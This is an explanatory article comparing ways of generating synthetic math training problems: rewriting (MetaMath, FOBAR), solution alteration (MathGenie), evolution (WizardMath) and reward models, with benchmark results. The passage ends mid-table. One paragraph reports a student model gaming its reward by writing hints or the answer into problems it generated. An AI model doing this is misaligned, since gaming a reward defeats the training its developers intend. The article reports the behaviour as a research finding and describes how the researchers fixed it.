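# Synthetic math problems for training language models: rewriting, evolution and topic mining compared

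## Training a solver on machine-written math problems

A language model learns to solve math problems mostly from worked examples, and people have written far fewer good ones than a model can use. Researchers therefore have other language models write new problems, starting from a small set of human-written seed problems, usually with known answers. They use three families of methods. Rewriting rephrases a seed problem, or supplies its answer and asks for one of the numbers originally given, while keeping the underlying mathematics. MetaMath, a dataset from 2023, is the usual example. Evolution has a model make a problem harder, easier or different, often over several rounds, as in WizardMath, also from 2023. Topic mining extracts topics and key points (the specific theorems or techniques a problem needs) from existing material, then writes new problems that combine them.

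### Why the human-written problems run short

Most of this work takes its seed problems from two datasets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Human workers wrote the problems, 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 7,500 of them for training. Together the two datasets have just under 15,000 training problems, which is very little for a model with billions of adjustable parameters.

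Cobbe and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on GSM8K and estimated that it would probably need at least a hundred times more data, or about 750,000 problems, to solve 80% of the test. The estimate is rough because accuracy did not follow a trend they could extrapolate, and newer models are much stronger to begin with. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MathScale*, still gave the small size of the two training sets as their reason for generating problems by machine.

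A remedy that takes less effort is to collect more solutions to the same problems. In resampling, a model that already solves such problems well, the teacher, works through each problem many times with some randomness, and the researchers keep the solutions that end in the known answer. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) gives a small example in which several sampled solutions to one problem all arrive at 10, some in two calculation steps and some in one. The model being trained, the student, is therefore trained on more than one correct route. Checking the final answer is an imperfect filter because a solution can reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

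Resampling also has diminishing returns. In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) collected up to 32 correct teacher solutions for each of 1,833 mathematics questions from SuperGPQA, a collection separate from GSM8K and MATH. They trained students of 7 and 8 billion parameters on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these solutions per question. Accuracy rose with the number of solutions, but each additional solution helped less, and with the weaker of two teachers, accuracy began to level off within this range.

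Their explanation treats the questions and the teacher together as a fixed stock of small, learnable units of skill. The first few solutions expose the common units; the rare ones turn up only now and then. If the units' frequencies follow a power law, with a long tail of rare ones, the student's accuracy after *r* solutions per question is roughly

$$P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

where $P_\infty$ is the best accuracy that this stock can give and $A$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that the researchers fit to the data. Each doubling of *r* shrinks the remaining gap to $P_\infty$ by the same factor, $2^{-\alpha}$, while the number of solutions to pay for doubles. A stronger teacher raised the ceiling, and new human-written questions add material that resampling cannot supply. Whether questions that a model derives from the old ones do so too is much less obvious, and the case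 for synthetic problems depends on it.

### From seed problem to test score

*FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) provides a concrete example of the whole pipeline. Its seeds are the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. A problem generator, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, receives an instruction, usually with one or more seeds, and writes new problems until there are 150,000 for each method under study, about ten times the number of seeds. The researchers delete exact duplicates and any problem that shares too much text with a test problem.

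Next the teacher, a smaller model specialised in mathematics (Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct), writes a step-by-step solution to each new problem. This teacher solves 83.6% of the MATH test, so it fails on about one competition problem in six, and new problems often have no answer key to check its solutions against. A filter may therefore drop problems that look unsolvable or on which several attempts disagree. Filters vary widely, and for most of their experiments Seegmiller and colleagues kept the first solution to every problem. The student, DeepSeek-Math-7B, then trains on the data for five passes and is tested on problems that were not in it.

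The student's accuracy on those tests measures the quality of the data. This comparison works only if every method uses the same student, the same teacher, and a matched budget, meaning the same number of training examples or model calls. Otherwise a method can score higher because it used a better teacher or a larger budget.

The student in this pipeline learns by supervised fine-tuning. Given a problem $x$ and a written solution $y$, training adjusts the student's parameters $\theta$ to make that solution more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by minimising

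$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The sum is large when the student gave low probabilities to the tokens the teacher wrote. Because the student imitates the whole text, the solution steps matter as well as the final answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

Reinforcement learning needs only a problem and an answer that a program can check, not a written solution. The student attempts each problem several times, a program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. The accuracy of the reference answer therefore matters more, because a wrong one leads training to reward mistakes and penalise correct work. Difficulty also matters. In versions that compare a student's attempts at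 the same problem, the student learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves.

### One word problem, three methods

GSM8K includes a problem about Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes four into muffins and sells the rest at $2 each. Her daily income is therefore (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = $18. (The problem belongs to the test questions, so a careful pipeline would never use it as a seed.)

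- Rewriting would tell the same story in other words, or make a backward problem of it, which states that Janet earns $18 a day and asks for the price of one egg.
- Evolution would add conditions, for instance that the price drops to $1.50 for every egg after the fortieth in a week, and ask for her weekly income ($114.50).
- Topic mining would drop the ducks, record "money" as the topic and "multiplying a quantity by a unit price" as a key point, add percentages from some other seed, and produce a bakery that makes 120 rolls, throws away 5% and sells the rest at 50 cents each ($57).

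Rewritten problems come with known answers. Rephrasing leaves the answer at $18, and the backward problem's answer, $2, appears in the original text, so a program can still check the teacher's solutions. The evolved problem and the bakery problem have no known answers until a model solves them. The common substitute is a majority vote, in which a model solves the problem several times and the most frequent answer is taken as likely correct. Evolution and topic mining move further from the seed problem to gain variety. Tang and colleagues turned to topic mining because they thought MetaMath's and WizardMath's problems stayed too close to the originals to grow into a very large dataset.

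### What the tests measure

The training problems in GSM8K and MATH serve as seeds, and their separate test problems are used for evaluation. GSM8K tests whether a model can read an everyday situation correctly and complete a short chain of arithmetic. MATH covers seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty, and most of its problems require more than applying a school method directly. Every solution ends in a boxed answer, which a program extracts and compares with the reference answer, treating equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. In 2021, the large models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested solved between 3.0% and 6.9% of the MATH problems. On a sample of 20 problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%.

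Since the seed problems come from the same two sources as these tests, good scores may reflect practice on familiar types of problem. Researchers use other tests to see how well the training carries over to different problems. CollegeMath, which Tang and colleagues compiled from nine textbooks, has 2,818 test exercises in subjects up to linear algebra and differential equations. More than half of the exercises come from two books, one on beginning and intermediate algebra and one on precalculus, so the name slightly overstates the test's level.

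*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tests robustness with eight variations of each GSM8K test problem, 10,552 in all. GPT-4 drafted them and human annotators corrected almost a fifth. Some variations of Janet's problem only change numbers or wording, while another adds a pet parrot that eats two eggs, which a neighbour replaces. Another omits the number of eggs laid, and the right response is to point that out. Seegmiller and colleagues exclude this last type from their scoring.

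Any study of synthetic data should include such a test, because GSM8K scores alone can make the weaker solver look stronger. In Li and colleagues' results, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on MetaMath's problems beat GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K, 77.8% to 73.6%, but did worse on the variations, 56.3% to 61.2%.

*OlympiadBench* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2024) provides harder material, with 8,476 mathematics and physics problems from international and Chinese competitions and from the hardest parts of China's college entrance exam. Studies of small solvers use only a subset of it. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) uses 675 English mathematics problems without images, and Seegmiller and colleagues test on the same number.

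AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a qualifying round for the USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to score and hard to guess. According to Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), a results page from a company that tests models, the median contestant solves between four and six problems. There are two exams a year, so UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026*, a ready-made version for testing models, has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points. To reduce random variation in its scores, Vals AI ran each model eight times on both the 2024 and the 2025 problems and averaged the results.

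### Where the strongest models stand

Frontier models now solve nearly everything on the tests in this group for which 2026 scores exist. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the May report of the evaluation platform MathArena, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 97% on AIME 2026. A month later, Doroshenko (2026) listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 100% in *AI Benchmark Digest*. On a 500-problem sample of MATH, Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) ranked Gemini 3 Pro first in January with 96.4%, and the company has since stopped running the test on new models. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* gives GPT-5 at its high setting 99.4%, while Vals AI measured 96.0% for GPT-5. Differences in the model's settings, the choice of problems or the software that reads the answers could each explain this gap, which is wider than the gap between the leading models on either list. Scores on GSM8K were close to the maximum much earlier,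 and He and colleagues already cited 97.0% for GPT-4 in 2024.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when differences in score no longer separate models of different ability. GPT-4V, the best model of early 2024, scored 17.97% on OlympiadBench, but models now routinely solve much harder problems. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions with known answers, and one remained unsolved after a new generation of models tried them in September 2026.

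The same tests are far from saturated for a small student. *Beyond Benchmarks* says final-answer competitions such as AIME remain useful for grading smaller models and measuring the effect of a new method. In experiments by Seegmiller and colleagues, DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 64.2% on GSM8K, 36.2% on MATH, 22.6% on GSMPlus, 15.9% on CollegeMath and 5.3% on OlympiadBench before any fine-tuning. A student of this size that reaches 60% on MATH is still far behind the frontier, and the informative comparison is with an identical student trained on other data. MATH has been public since 2021, and Vals AI suspects that models may have already been trained on its test problems. Such a leak would inflate the score of every student built on the same base model, so it would distort the absolute scores more than the comparison between datasets.

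## Rewriting: new wordings and reversed questions

Because rewriting doesn't change a seed problem's mathematics, researchers know the answer to the new version before any model attempts it. In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) used this approach to expand the training problems of GSM8K and MATH into a dataset called MetaMathQA. Three of the four operations they combined produce new problems. The fourth, resampling, is a useful baseline for the others.

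### Four operations on one problem

In the running example, James buys 5 packs of beef that weigh 4 pounds each, at $5.50 a pound. The beef weighs 5 × 4 = 20 pounds and costs 20 × $5.50 = $110.

- **More solutions.** The problem stays as it is and a model solves it again. It might work out the price of one pack first ($22) and then multiply by five.
- **Rephrasing.** A model reads eight pairs of questions and paraphrases, then paraphrases the beef problem in the same manner. The answer is still 110.
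- **Self-verification.** An "x" replaces one of the numbers, and a model turns the question and its answer into a statement. James now buys x packs, he paid $110, and the problem asks for x.
- **FOBAR** (forward-backward reasoning). An "x" again replaces a number, but the original question stays in place. A fixed sentence after it supplies the answer, 110, and asks for x.

Self-verification and FOBAR both make backward problems, and here they lead to the same calculation. The x packs weigh 4x pounds and cost 5.50 × 4x = 22x dollars, so

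$$22x = 110 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = 5$$

The original takes two multiplications, while the backward version requires the student to set up and solve an equation. Hiding the 4 or the 5.50 instead of the 5 gives two more problems. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) report in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* that GSM8K's test questions contain 3.8 numbers on average. A typical seed can therefore yield about four backward problems.

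Jiang and colleagues devised FOBAR to check answers, with no training involved. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. A model answered 23 in 24 of 40 attempts and 21 in the other 16, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong number. They then hid the 69 and had the model find it from each candidate answer. Given 21, the model recovered 69 in all ten attempts, and given 23 it got 75 every time. Yu and colleagues used the same construction to write training problems.

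Self-verification is more fragile than FOBAR because a model has to rewrite the text. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a class has 50 students, of whom 10 like baking, 5 like basketball and the rest like video games or music. Twice as many like music as basketball, so 25 like video games. In the rewritten version, the number who like video games is both 25 and twice the number who like basketball, which is a contradiction. The number who like music is missing, so nobody could work out the size of the class. FOBAR avoids such mistakes by leaving the original sentences unchanged.

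### Checking against a known answer

Whichever operation produced the problem, a teacher then solves it, and the researchers keep the example only if the final answer matches the reference:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{new}} = \left\{ \left(\hat q_i^{(j)}, \hat r_i^{(j)}, \hat a_i^{(j)}\right) : \hat a_i^{(j)} = a_i^{*} \right\}$$

Here $\hat q_i^{(j)}$ is the *j*-th new version of seed problem *i*, $\hat r_i^{(j)}$ is the teacher's reasoning, $\hat a_i^{(j)}$ is the teacher's final answer and $a_i^{*}$ is the reference answer. Yu and colleagues write this condition with the same $a_i^{*}$ for all four operations, but for a backward problem it must stand for the hidden number, so the target in the beef example is 5, not 110.

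The check takes little extra work because a program only compares two short strings, and the attempt that tests the problem also becomes the training example if it passes. No one has to read the new problem or compare answers from several solvers. A paraphrase that drops a condition or changes a quantity will usually lead the teacher to a different answer, which removes the example from the data. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which served as both problem generator and teacher, answered 76.30% of the rephrased questions correctly and 80.74% of the originals. The small gap suggests that paraphrasing spoiled few problems, and some of it may come from wording that was harder to follow but still correct.

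The rule removes spoiled problems, but it also removes sound ones that are too hard for the teacher. This matters more for MATH, where GPT-3.5-Turbo solved only about a third of the test problems. Some backward problems also have no single answer. If a school needs three 40-seat buses for x children, x could be anything from 81 to 120, but a solution passes only if it gives the original number. The rule may also be stricter than necessary, since Yu and colleagues found that the student still learned something from solutions with wrong final answers.

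The finished dataset has 395,000 examples, about 26 for each seed problem. About two fifths of them (155,000) pair the original human-written problems with new machine-written solutions. Another 130,000 are rephrased problems with solutions, and 55,000 each come from self-verification and FOBAR.

### How much each operation adds

LLaMA-2-7B, trained on all 395,000 examples, reached 66.5% on GSM8K and 19.8% on MATH. WizardMath, the best earlier open model of its size, had reached 54.9% and 10.7%. These 2023 results are now of historical interest, but the breakdown by operation is still informative. Yu and colleagues trained the same model on different parts of the data, once with the examples made from GSM8K and once with those made from MATH.

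| Training data | GSM8K seeds: GSM8K score | GSM8K seeds: MATH score | MATH seeds: GSM8K score | MATH seeds: MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 41.6% | 3.0% | 13.8% | 4.7% |
| More solutions | 59.6% | 4.4% | 28.4% | 12.9% |
| Rephrasing | 59.7% | 4.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |
| Both | 60.6% | 4.4% | 29.1% | 15.3% |
| All four operations | 64.4% | 5.7% | 34.6% | 17.7% |

The largest jump, from 41.6% to 59.6% on GSM8K, came from adding new solutions to existing problems. Rephrasing the problems did about equally well on GSM8K and slightly worse on MATH. Each rephrased problem also comes with a new solution, so the new wording itself probably added very little on GSM8K. Combining the two methods helped more on MATH, where the score rose from 12.9% to 15.3%. Adding backward problems then raised scores by 3.8 points on GSM8K and 2.4 on MATH. The larger LLaMA-2-13B showed the same pattern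 on GSM8K, scoring 66.0% with more solutions, 67.5% with rephrasing, 68.1% with both and 72.3% once backward problems were added.

Each step down the lower half of the table also enlarges the training set, since the GSM8K data includes 80,000 examples each of new solutions, rephrased problems and backward problems. For a fairer comparison, Yu and colleagues increased the number of new solutions to 240,000, the size of the full GSM8K mixture. Accuracy soon flattened with new solutions alone but kept rising with the mixture, for LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The new problems therefore contributed something that further resampling could not, although this test does not separate the effect of the paraphrases from that of the backward problems.

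A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of backward problems. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. For example, 2, 3, 4 and 12 give (2 × 3 − 4) × 12. The backward version swaps 24 with one of the numbers, so the player might have to make 2 from 24, 3, 4 and 12. Two students were each trained on 6,052 examples. The one trained only on forward solutions solved 10.2% of new games, while the one trained on about two thirds forward and one third backward examples solved 12.0%. The gain was larger on backward games, where the scores were 3.0% and 8.1%.

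Yu and colleagues turned GSM8K's test problems into 1,270 backward ones, which give the answer and ask for a number from the original problem. Earlier models did far worse on these than on the originals. In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and x% as much white fibre, 3 bolts in total, so x is 50. A model trained on the original data answered 60, and one trained on resampled solutions answered 2. MetaMath did much better on the backward set, but it had trained on tens of thousands of problems with the same phrasing, so its improvement on ordinary GSM8K problems is better evidence that training on backward problems helps with other kinds.

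Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared paraphrases, extra solutions and backward problems in *Reverse Thinking Makes LLMs Stronger Reasoners*, using a different teacher, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their student, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored 56.2% on GSM8K and 12.5% on MATH after training on the teacher's correct solutions. Paraphrases had almost no benefit here, with scores of 55.1% and 13.0%. A second correct solution per problem gave 59.1% and 14.8%. Their own method, which trains the student to solve each problem, write a backward version of it and solve that too, gave 60.9% and 15.3%. It beat the second solution by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 0.5 on MATH, and some of that gain may come from learning to write the backward question, which MetaMath's students never did. Backward problems seem to work best as part of a mixture, since FOBAR did poorly in later controlled comparisons when used alone.

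When Yu and colleagues added about 47,000 resampled solutions from an earlier study to subsets of MetaMathQA, accuracy fell at every subset size they tried, from 20,000 to 100,000 examples.

### Does diversity explain the gains?

Yu and colleagues attribute the success of the new problems to their diversity, which they measure as a *diversity gain*. For a base dataset $B$ and new examples $n_1, \dots, n_M$, the gain $G$ is

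$$G = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \; \min_{b \in B} \; \lVert f(n_k) - f(b) \rVert^2$$

The function *f* is an embedding model from OpenAI, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. The formula takes the squared distance from each new example to its nearest neighbour in the base set, then averages these distances over all the new examples. An exact copy of a base example contributes zero. Three new examples at squared distances of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30 from their nearest neighbours would give a gain of 0.12.

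Yu and colleagues started with 80,000 more-solutions examples, and LLaMA-2-7B trained on these scored 59.6% on GSM8K. They then added 20,000 examples of each kind separately. Another 20,000 solutions had a diversity gain of only 0.05 and improved accuracy by 0.1 points. Rephrased problems improved it by 0.4 points, FOBAR by 2.3 and self-verification by 2.6, and the diversity gain rose in the same order. They report a correlation of 0.972 between diversity and accuracy.

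That number is less conclusive than it looks, because it rests on only four kinds of data. These fall into two clusters, with the forward kinds near zero and the backward kinds around 2.5 points, so any feature that distinguishes backward problems from forward ones, even the presence of the letter x, will correlate strongly with accuracy. The order within each cluster means little, since 0.3 points is about four of GSM8K's test problems. The experiment is decent evidence that 20,000 backward problems helped more at that stage than 20,000 extra solutions or paraphrases, but weak evidence for a general rule that more diversity means more accuracy.

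The measure compares new examples only with old ones, not with each other, so 20,000 copies of a single strange problem would score very well. Nonsense would also score well if nothing in the base set resembled it. Examples therefore have to be filtered for correctness first, but unfamiliar text would still score well even if the mathematics were familiar.

As another possible explanation, Yu and colleagues speculate that MetaMathQA may be easier to learn from, because its text was much more predictable to LLaMA-2-7B than GSM8K's human-written solutions. This would help explain why machine-written solutions to the old problems already brought such a large gain.

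### Changing the numbers without breaking the problem

Every number in a MetaMath problem comes from the seed problem or its answer. A generator that chooses new numbers can produce many more problems, but it can also produce impossible ones, because the numbers in a problem constrain each other in unstated ways. Suppose Maria pays $20 for a book and two pens, and the book costs $14, so each pen costs $3. If a model changes the price of the book to $26, the problem still reads well, but each pen now costs minus $3.

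Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MathGenie*, illustrate the danger with such a problem, in which part of a purchase costs more than the whole. *MathDebugger* (2025), a benchmark of faulty machine-written questions, covers four types of flaw: contradictions, missing conditions, unrealistic results, and wording that is ambiguous, ungrammatical or redundant. MetaMath's check would catch many such problems, but it needs a known answer to compare with, and there is none once the numbers have changed.

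MathGenie reverses the order of work by starting from the solution. A 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 model alters the human-written solutions in GSM8K and MATH without changing the problems. Its instructions are to replace the objects and verbs, add a step, change the numbers, or replace both numbers and variables. The model then alters the results again over several rounds, and they drift further from the originals each time. In Maria's case, a model that raises the price of the book inside the solution has to write 20 − 26 in the next step, where the error is easy to see. This doesn't guarantee a sensible result, but the model chooses its numbers while writing out the arithmetic that uses them.

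A second Llama-2 model then translates each altered solution back into a problem. Lu and colleagues trained it on the human-written pairs, with the solution as input and the problem as output. In their example, the solution multiplies 3 days by 10 soccer balls a day and adds 10 balls for a gym class, for a total of 40. The model turns this into a problem about Jack, who runs his school's equipment room and has to hand out the balls.

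This freedom makes the check less reliable. A separate solver works out each new problem using text and program code. Lu and colleagues drop problems on which its solutions disagree, then have the same solver verify the remaining solutions with more code. They tested the verification step on problems with known answers. Of the solutions that passed, 89.3% were correct on GSM8K but only 64.5% on MATH. Comparing solutions with the known answers would have removed every wrong final answer. The filtering still raised the trained student's accuracy by 1.2 points on GSM8K and 1.3 on MATH.

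The pipeline produced 170,000 new examples. Lu and colleagues compared it with other ways of making problems by training Mistral-7B on each kind of data and testing the resulting models on GSM8K, MATH and three other sets of math problems.

| Source of the new problems | GSM8K | MATH | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed data only) | 74.2% | 42.2% | 65.9% |
| MetaMath | 79.5% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
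| Direct alteration | 78.8% | 43.0% | 70.6% |
| Direct alteration, with the solution in view | 79.2% | 44.2% | 69.5% |
| MathGenie | 80.5% | 45.1% | 72.0% |

MathGenie has the highest score in every column, but it leads MetaMath by only one point on GSM8K and half a point on MATH. Each of the four sources adds at least 3.6 points to the average, more than the difference between the best and worst of them. Among the other tests, direct alteration did slightly better than MathGenie on SVAMP, and MetaMath did on Simuleq. If impossible problems were as harmful as the motivating example suggests, direct alteration should have trailed by more. Showing the model the solution while it altered the problem did not help on average, so any advantage MathGenie has seems to come from altering the solution itself or from the resulting variety.

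There is some evidence that variety helps. When Lu and colleagues made the same number of altered solutions in a single round, straight from the originals, the average fell from 72.0% to 70.7%. More data also helped. The average was 68.2% with an eighth of the new examples, 69.6% with a quarter, 70.9% with half and 72.0% with all of them. Each doubling added between 1.1 and 1.4 points, with little sign of levelling off in this range.

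### Keeping the answer in reinforcement learning

Rewriting suits reinforcement learning particularly well, because a rewritten problem can reuse the seed's answer and nobody has to write a new solution. In *Harder Is Better*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems to make them harder while keeping their answers fixed.

In one seed problem, two friends buy a cake for 6 euros. One has a five-dollar bill and a euro is worth $1.25, so the other has to pay the remaining 2 euros. OpenAI's o3 rewrote such problems by wrapping them in a long, irrelevant story, restating them with an invented term (here a "euro-gap"), or hiding one of the numbers behind another problem. In the last version, the solver first has to find two positive integers whose sum is 9 and whose squares add up to 41. These are 4 and 5, and the exchange rate is the larger divided by the smaller, 1.25.

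Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each kind of rewrite together with the original MATH problems, using the same amount of training each time. Training on the original problems alone gave an average score of 39.90% over six tests. Adding MetaMath's paraphrases raised this by 0.83 points, stories by 1.05, invented terms by 1.34, hidden sub-problems by 1.63, and all three harder kinds together by 2.27. Plain rewording still helps a much newer student model a little, and rewrites that demand extra work help more. On AIME 2024, however, the original problems alone gave a higher score than the full set (26.46% against 24.58%). When the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the problems instead of o3, the average rose by 1.19 points, about half as much.

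Reinforcement learning also tolerates broken rewrites fairly well. If a rewrite changes the correct answer, the student model will almost never produce the old one, which is still used for grading. When every attempt at a problem fails, the problem has no effect on training under the method Dai and colleagues use, so it mainly wastes computing time. Such cases were probably rare here. In samples of 100 problems of each kind, o3 judged that 97% to 99% had kept their answers, though o3 had also written the rewrites. Producing all 22,500 rewrites cost about $184.

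Rewriting can also make a problem easier. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) does this for problems that a student never solves. A model adds four or ten answer options, or shows part of the answer, such as a 1 followed by two blanks for 101. The student still has to write out the full value, not just an option's letter, because the aim is for it to get better at solving the original, open-ended problem.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@1*, wanted rewritten problems for a different reason. During reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems, a student's solutions become increasingly alike, which leaves it fewer new approaches to try. Adding 36,000 of MetaMath's paraphrases to 12,000 MATH problems slowed this loss of variety and raised the share of test problems that the student solved at least once in 32 attempts. But Liang and colleagues were wary of paraphrases from an outside model,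 because they can change the original problem's meaning and often stay close to its wording.

Their alternative combines MathGenie's back-translation with MetaMath's fixed answer. The student takes one of its own correct solutions to a problem it often gets wrong, and writes a new problem from that solution alone. Since the solution contains the information needed to reconstruct the problem, the new version should have the same answer. The student then tries to solve it. At first Liang and colleagues rewarded any new problem the student could solve at least once, so the student learned to put heavy hints, or even the answer, into the text. They fixed this by rewarding only problems that the student solved some of the time, at a rate within a set range. The method raised average scores by about 3 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, across students of 3 to 32 billion parameters.

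Backward problems have also remained in use, and they now take more forms than masking a number. In *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 a problem and its solution and asked for three kinds of question. The first swaps the answer with some of the original conditions, much as FOBAR does. The second takes an intermediate result and asks what must have been true to produce it. The third plants an error in the solution for the student to find. Many competition problems have only one or two numbers worth hiding, but their solutions have many steps, and each step can supply a question of the second or third kind.

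## Evolution: making problems harder or easier in rounds

Evolution changes the mathematics of a seed problem, whereas paraphrases and backward problems keep it much the same. The seed's answer no longer applies to an evolved problem, so the quality of the data depends on how well models can write sound problems and solve them.

The idea comes from Evol-Instruct, a method the earlier WizardLM project used to make general chatbot instructions more complex. In *WizardMath* (2023), researchers from Microsoft, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences adapted it to GSM8K and MATH. Their first model built on LLaMA-2-7B scored 54.9% on GSM8K, and the one in a later revision of the paper scored 84.1%.

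### Three rounds up, two rounds down

In an upward round, GPT-4 makes a problem harder by adding constraints, replacing general statements with concrete detail, or requiring more reasoning steps. In a downward round, it simplifies the problem or writes an easier one on a different topic. The researchers added downward rounds, which Evol-Instruct lacked, so that the data would cover grade-school mathematics as well as hard high-school problems. Each seed problem goes through three upward and two downward rounds, and every round starts from the output of the previous one.

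The instruction for each round has four steps. GPT-4 first lists the parts of the problem it could change, such as variables, conditions, people and actions. It then plans changes to at least three of them, and the plan must not introduce a quantity without a clear way to determine its value. Next it writes the new version, which may be at most 30 words longer than the old one in an upward round and 20 in a downward round. Finally it rereads the result and corrects anything unreasonable, which is the only review at this stage.

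The researchers generated six versions of every seed in each round. Five rounds with about 15,000 seeds produced 450,000 new problems. After adding the seeds and removing 17,000 duplicates, they had 448,000. They dropped another 30,000 to keep test problems out of the training data, which left 418,000. GPT-4 then wrote the step-by-step solutions, with no known answers to check them against.

### How an evolved problem can break

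One of the paper's own examples is about Ken, who cycles 30 miles in 20 minutes when it rains and 10 miles in 20 minutes when it snows. In one week it rains three times and snows four times, and he rides for an hour a day. He covers 90 miles on a rainy day and 30 on a snowy one, so the total is

$$3 \times 90 + 4 \times 30 = 390 \text{ miles}$$

A person wrote this seed problem, although its speeds are unrealistic. The paper prints only the seed and a final evolved version. Splitting the changes into two rounds shows where the problem starts to go wrong.

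The first round produces a problem that is harder than the seed and still sound. Ken now rides for an hour and a half each day, and his speed drops by 10% after the first hour. He covers 90 + 40.5 = 130.5 miles on a rainy day and 30 + 13.5 = 43.5 miles on a snowy day, for a total of 565.5 miles over the week.

The second round adds sunny days, on which he cycles 20 miles in 20 minutes. The week now has four rainy days, three snowy days and two sunny days, which makes nine days of riding in a seven-day week. Each change looks reasonable by itself, and the contradiction appears only when someone adds up the days. A solver that doesn't add them up will get 826.5 miles. Several attempts could easily agree on this number, and a majority vote would then accept it. Another round would then build on the faulty version.

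Other examples in the same appendix go wrong in different ways. One seed problem says a snake is 10 feet long and its head is a tenth of that, and asks for the length of the rest of its body (9 feet). In the evolved version, the head is "a certain fraction" of an unspecified length, so the problem has no numerical answer. Another seed asks for the remainder when 2 × 12 × 22 × … × 92 is divided by 5, which is 4. The evolved version writes the product in compact notation but omits the first factor, which changes the remainder to 2. The new problem is still valid, but reusing the old answer would teach a model a mistake.

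Some of the changes also fail to make a problem harder. In one problem, the solver must find the smallest positive integer whose cube ends in 888, which is 192. The evolved version also requires the integer to be divisible by 3, but 192 already is, so the answer stays the same. The evolved version of a greatest common divisor problem only adds an instruction to use the Euclidean algorithm, which serves as a hint. A dozen printed examples are too few to show how common such flaws are among 418,000 problems, but the researchers chose them to illustrate greater complexity and diversity.

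### Scoring the problem as well as the solution

The researchers expected evolution to get out of control at times, and they trained an *instruction reward model* to judge problems. They ran another five rounds of evolution, which gave them 90,000 problems in groups of six: a seed and its five descendants. GPT-4 ranked each group, placing difficult and clearly defined problems first. The reward model then learned to reproduce the order by giving every problem a score. For a pair in which GPT-4 preferred problem *j* to problem *k*, training minimises

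$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r_j - r_k - m\right)$$

where $r_j$ and $r_k$ are the two scores, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $m$ is a margin by which the better problem should lead. If the margin is 1, a lead of 2 gives a loss of 0.31 and a tie gives 1.31. Training therefore pushes the two scores apart until the preferred problem is comfortably ahead.

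A single ranking covers both difficulty and clarity, which can conflict. In one printed example, the task is to find the total number of pages someone reads in a year that may have 12 or 13 months, at six to eight novels a month and 200 to 350 pages per novel. The total has no definite value. GPT-4 noted that the wording could be clearer but gave credit for complexity, ranking the problem third of six, ahead of a clear question about how far James runs in a week. A reward model trained on such rankings may learn to favour some unsolvable problems.

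A second model, the *process reward model*, was trained on GPT-4's judgements of individual steps and scores each step of a solution. In one example, a farm has 30 cows and 10 sheep, a zoo has 60 cows and 20 sheep, and the task is to find the total number of animals. A faulty solution leaves out the zoo's sheep and gets 100 instead of 120. The process reward model gave each of the first six steps more than 0.9, but it gave the mistaken addition 0.11 and the final answer 0.06. The whole solution gets the lowest step score, in this case 0.06. Another reward model, which scored only the solution as a whole, gave it 0.89.

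Both scores enter the reinforcement learning that follows supervised fine-tuning. The student attempts a problem, and its reward is

$$r = r^q \cdot r^a$$

where $r^q$ is the score of the problem and $r^a$ the score of the solution. Suppose a good solution scores 0.9. It earns 0.72 on a problem that scores 0.8, but only 0.18 on one that scores 0.2. All attempts at the same problem share the same $r^q$, so this factor doesn't change which attempt is best. It makes well-regarded problems count for more in training and poor ones for less. The problems remain in the data, and the supervised stage uses them without any such weighting.

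| Training stage | LLaMA-2-7B: GSM8K | LLaMA-2-7B: MATH | Mistral-7B: GSM8K | Mistral-7B: MATH |
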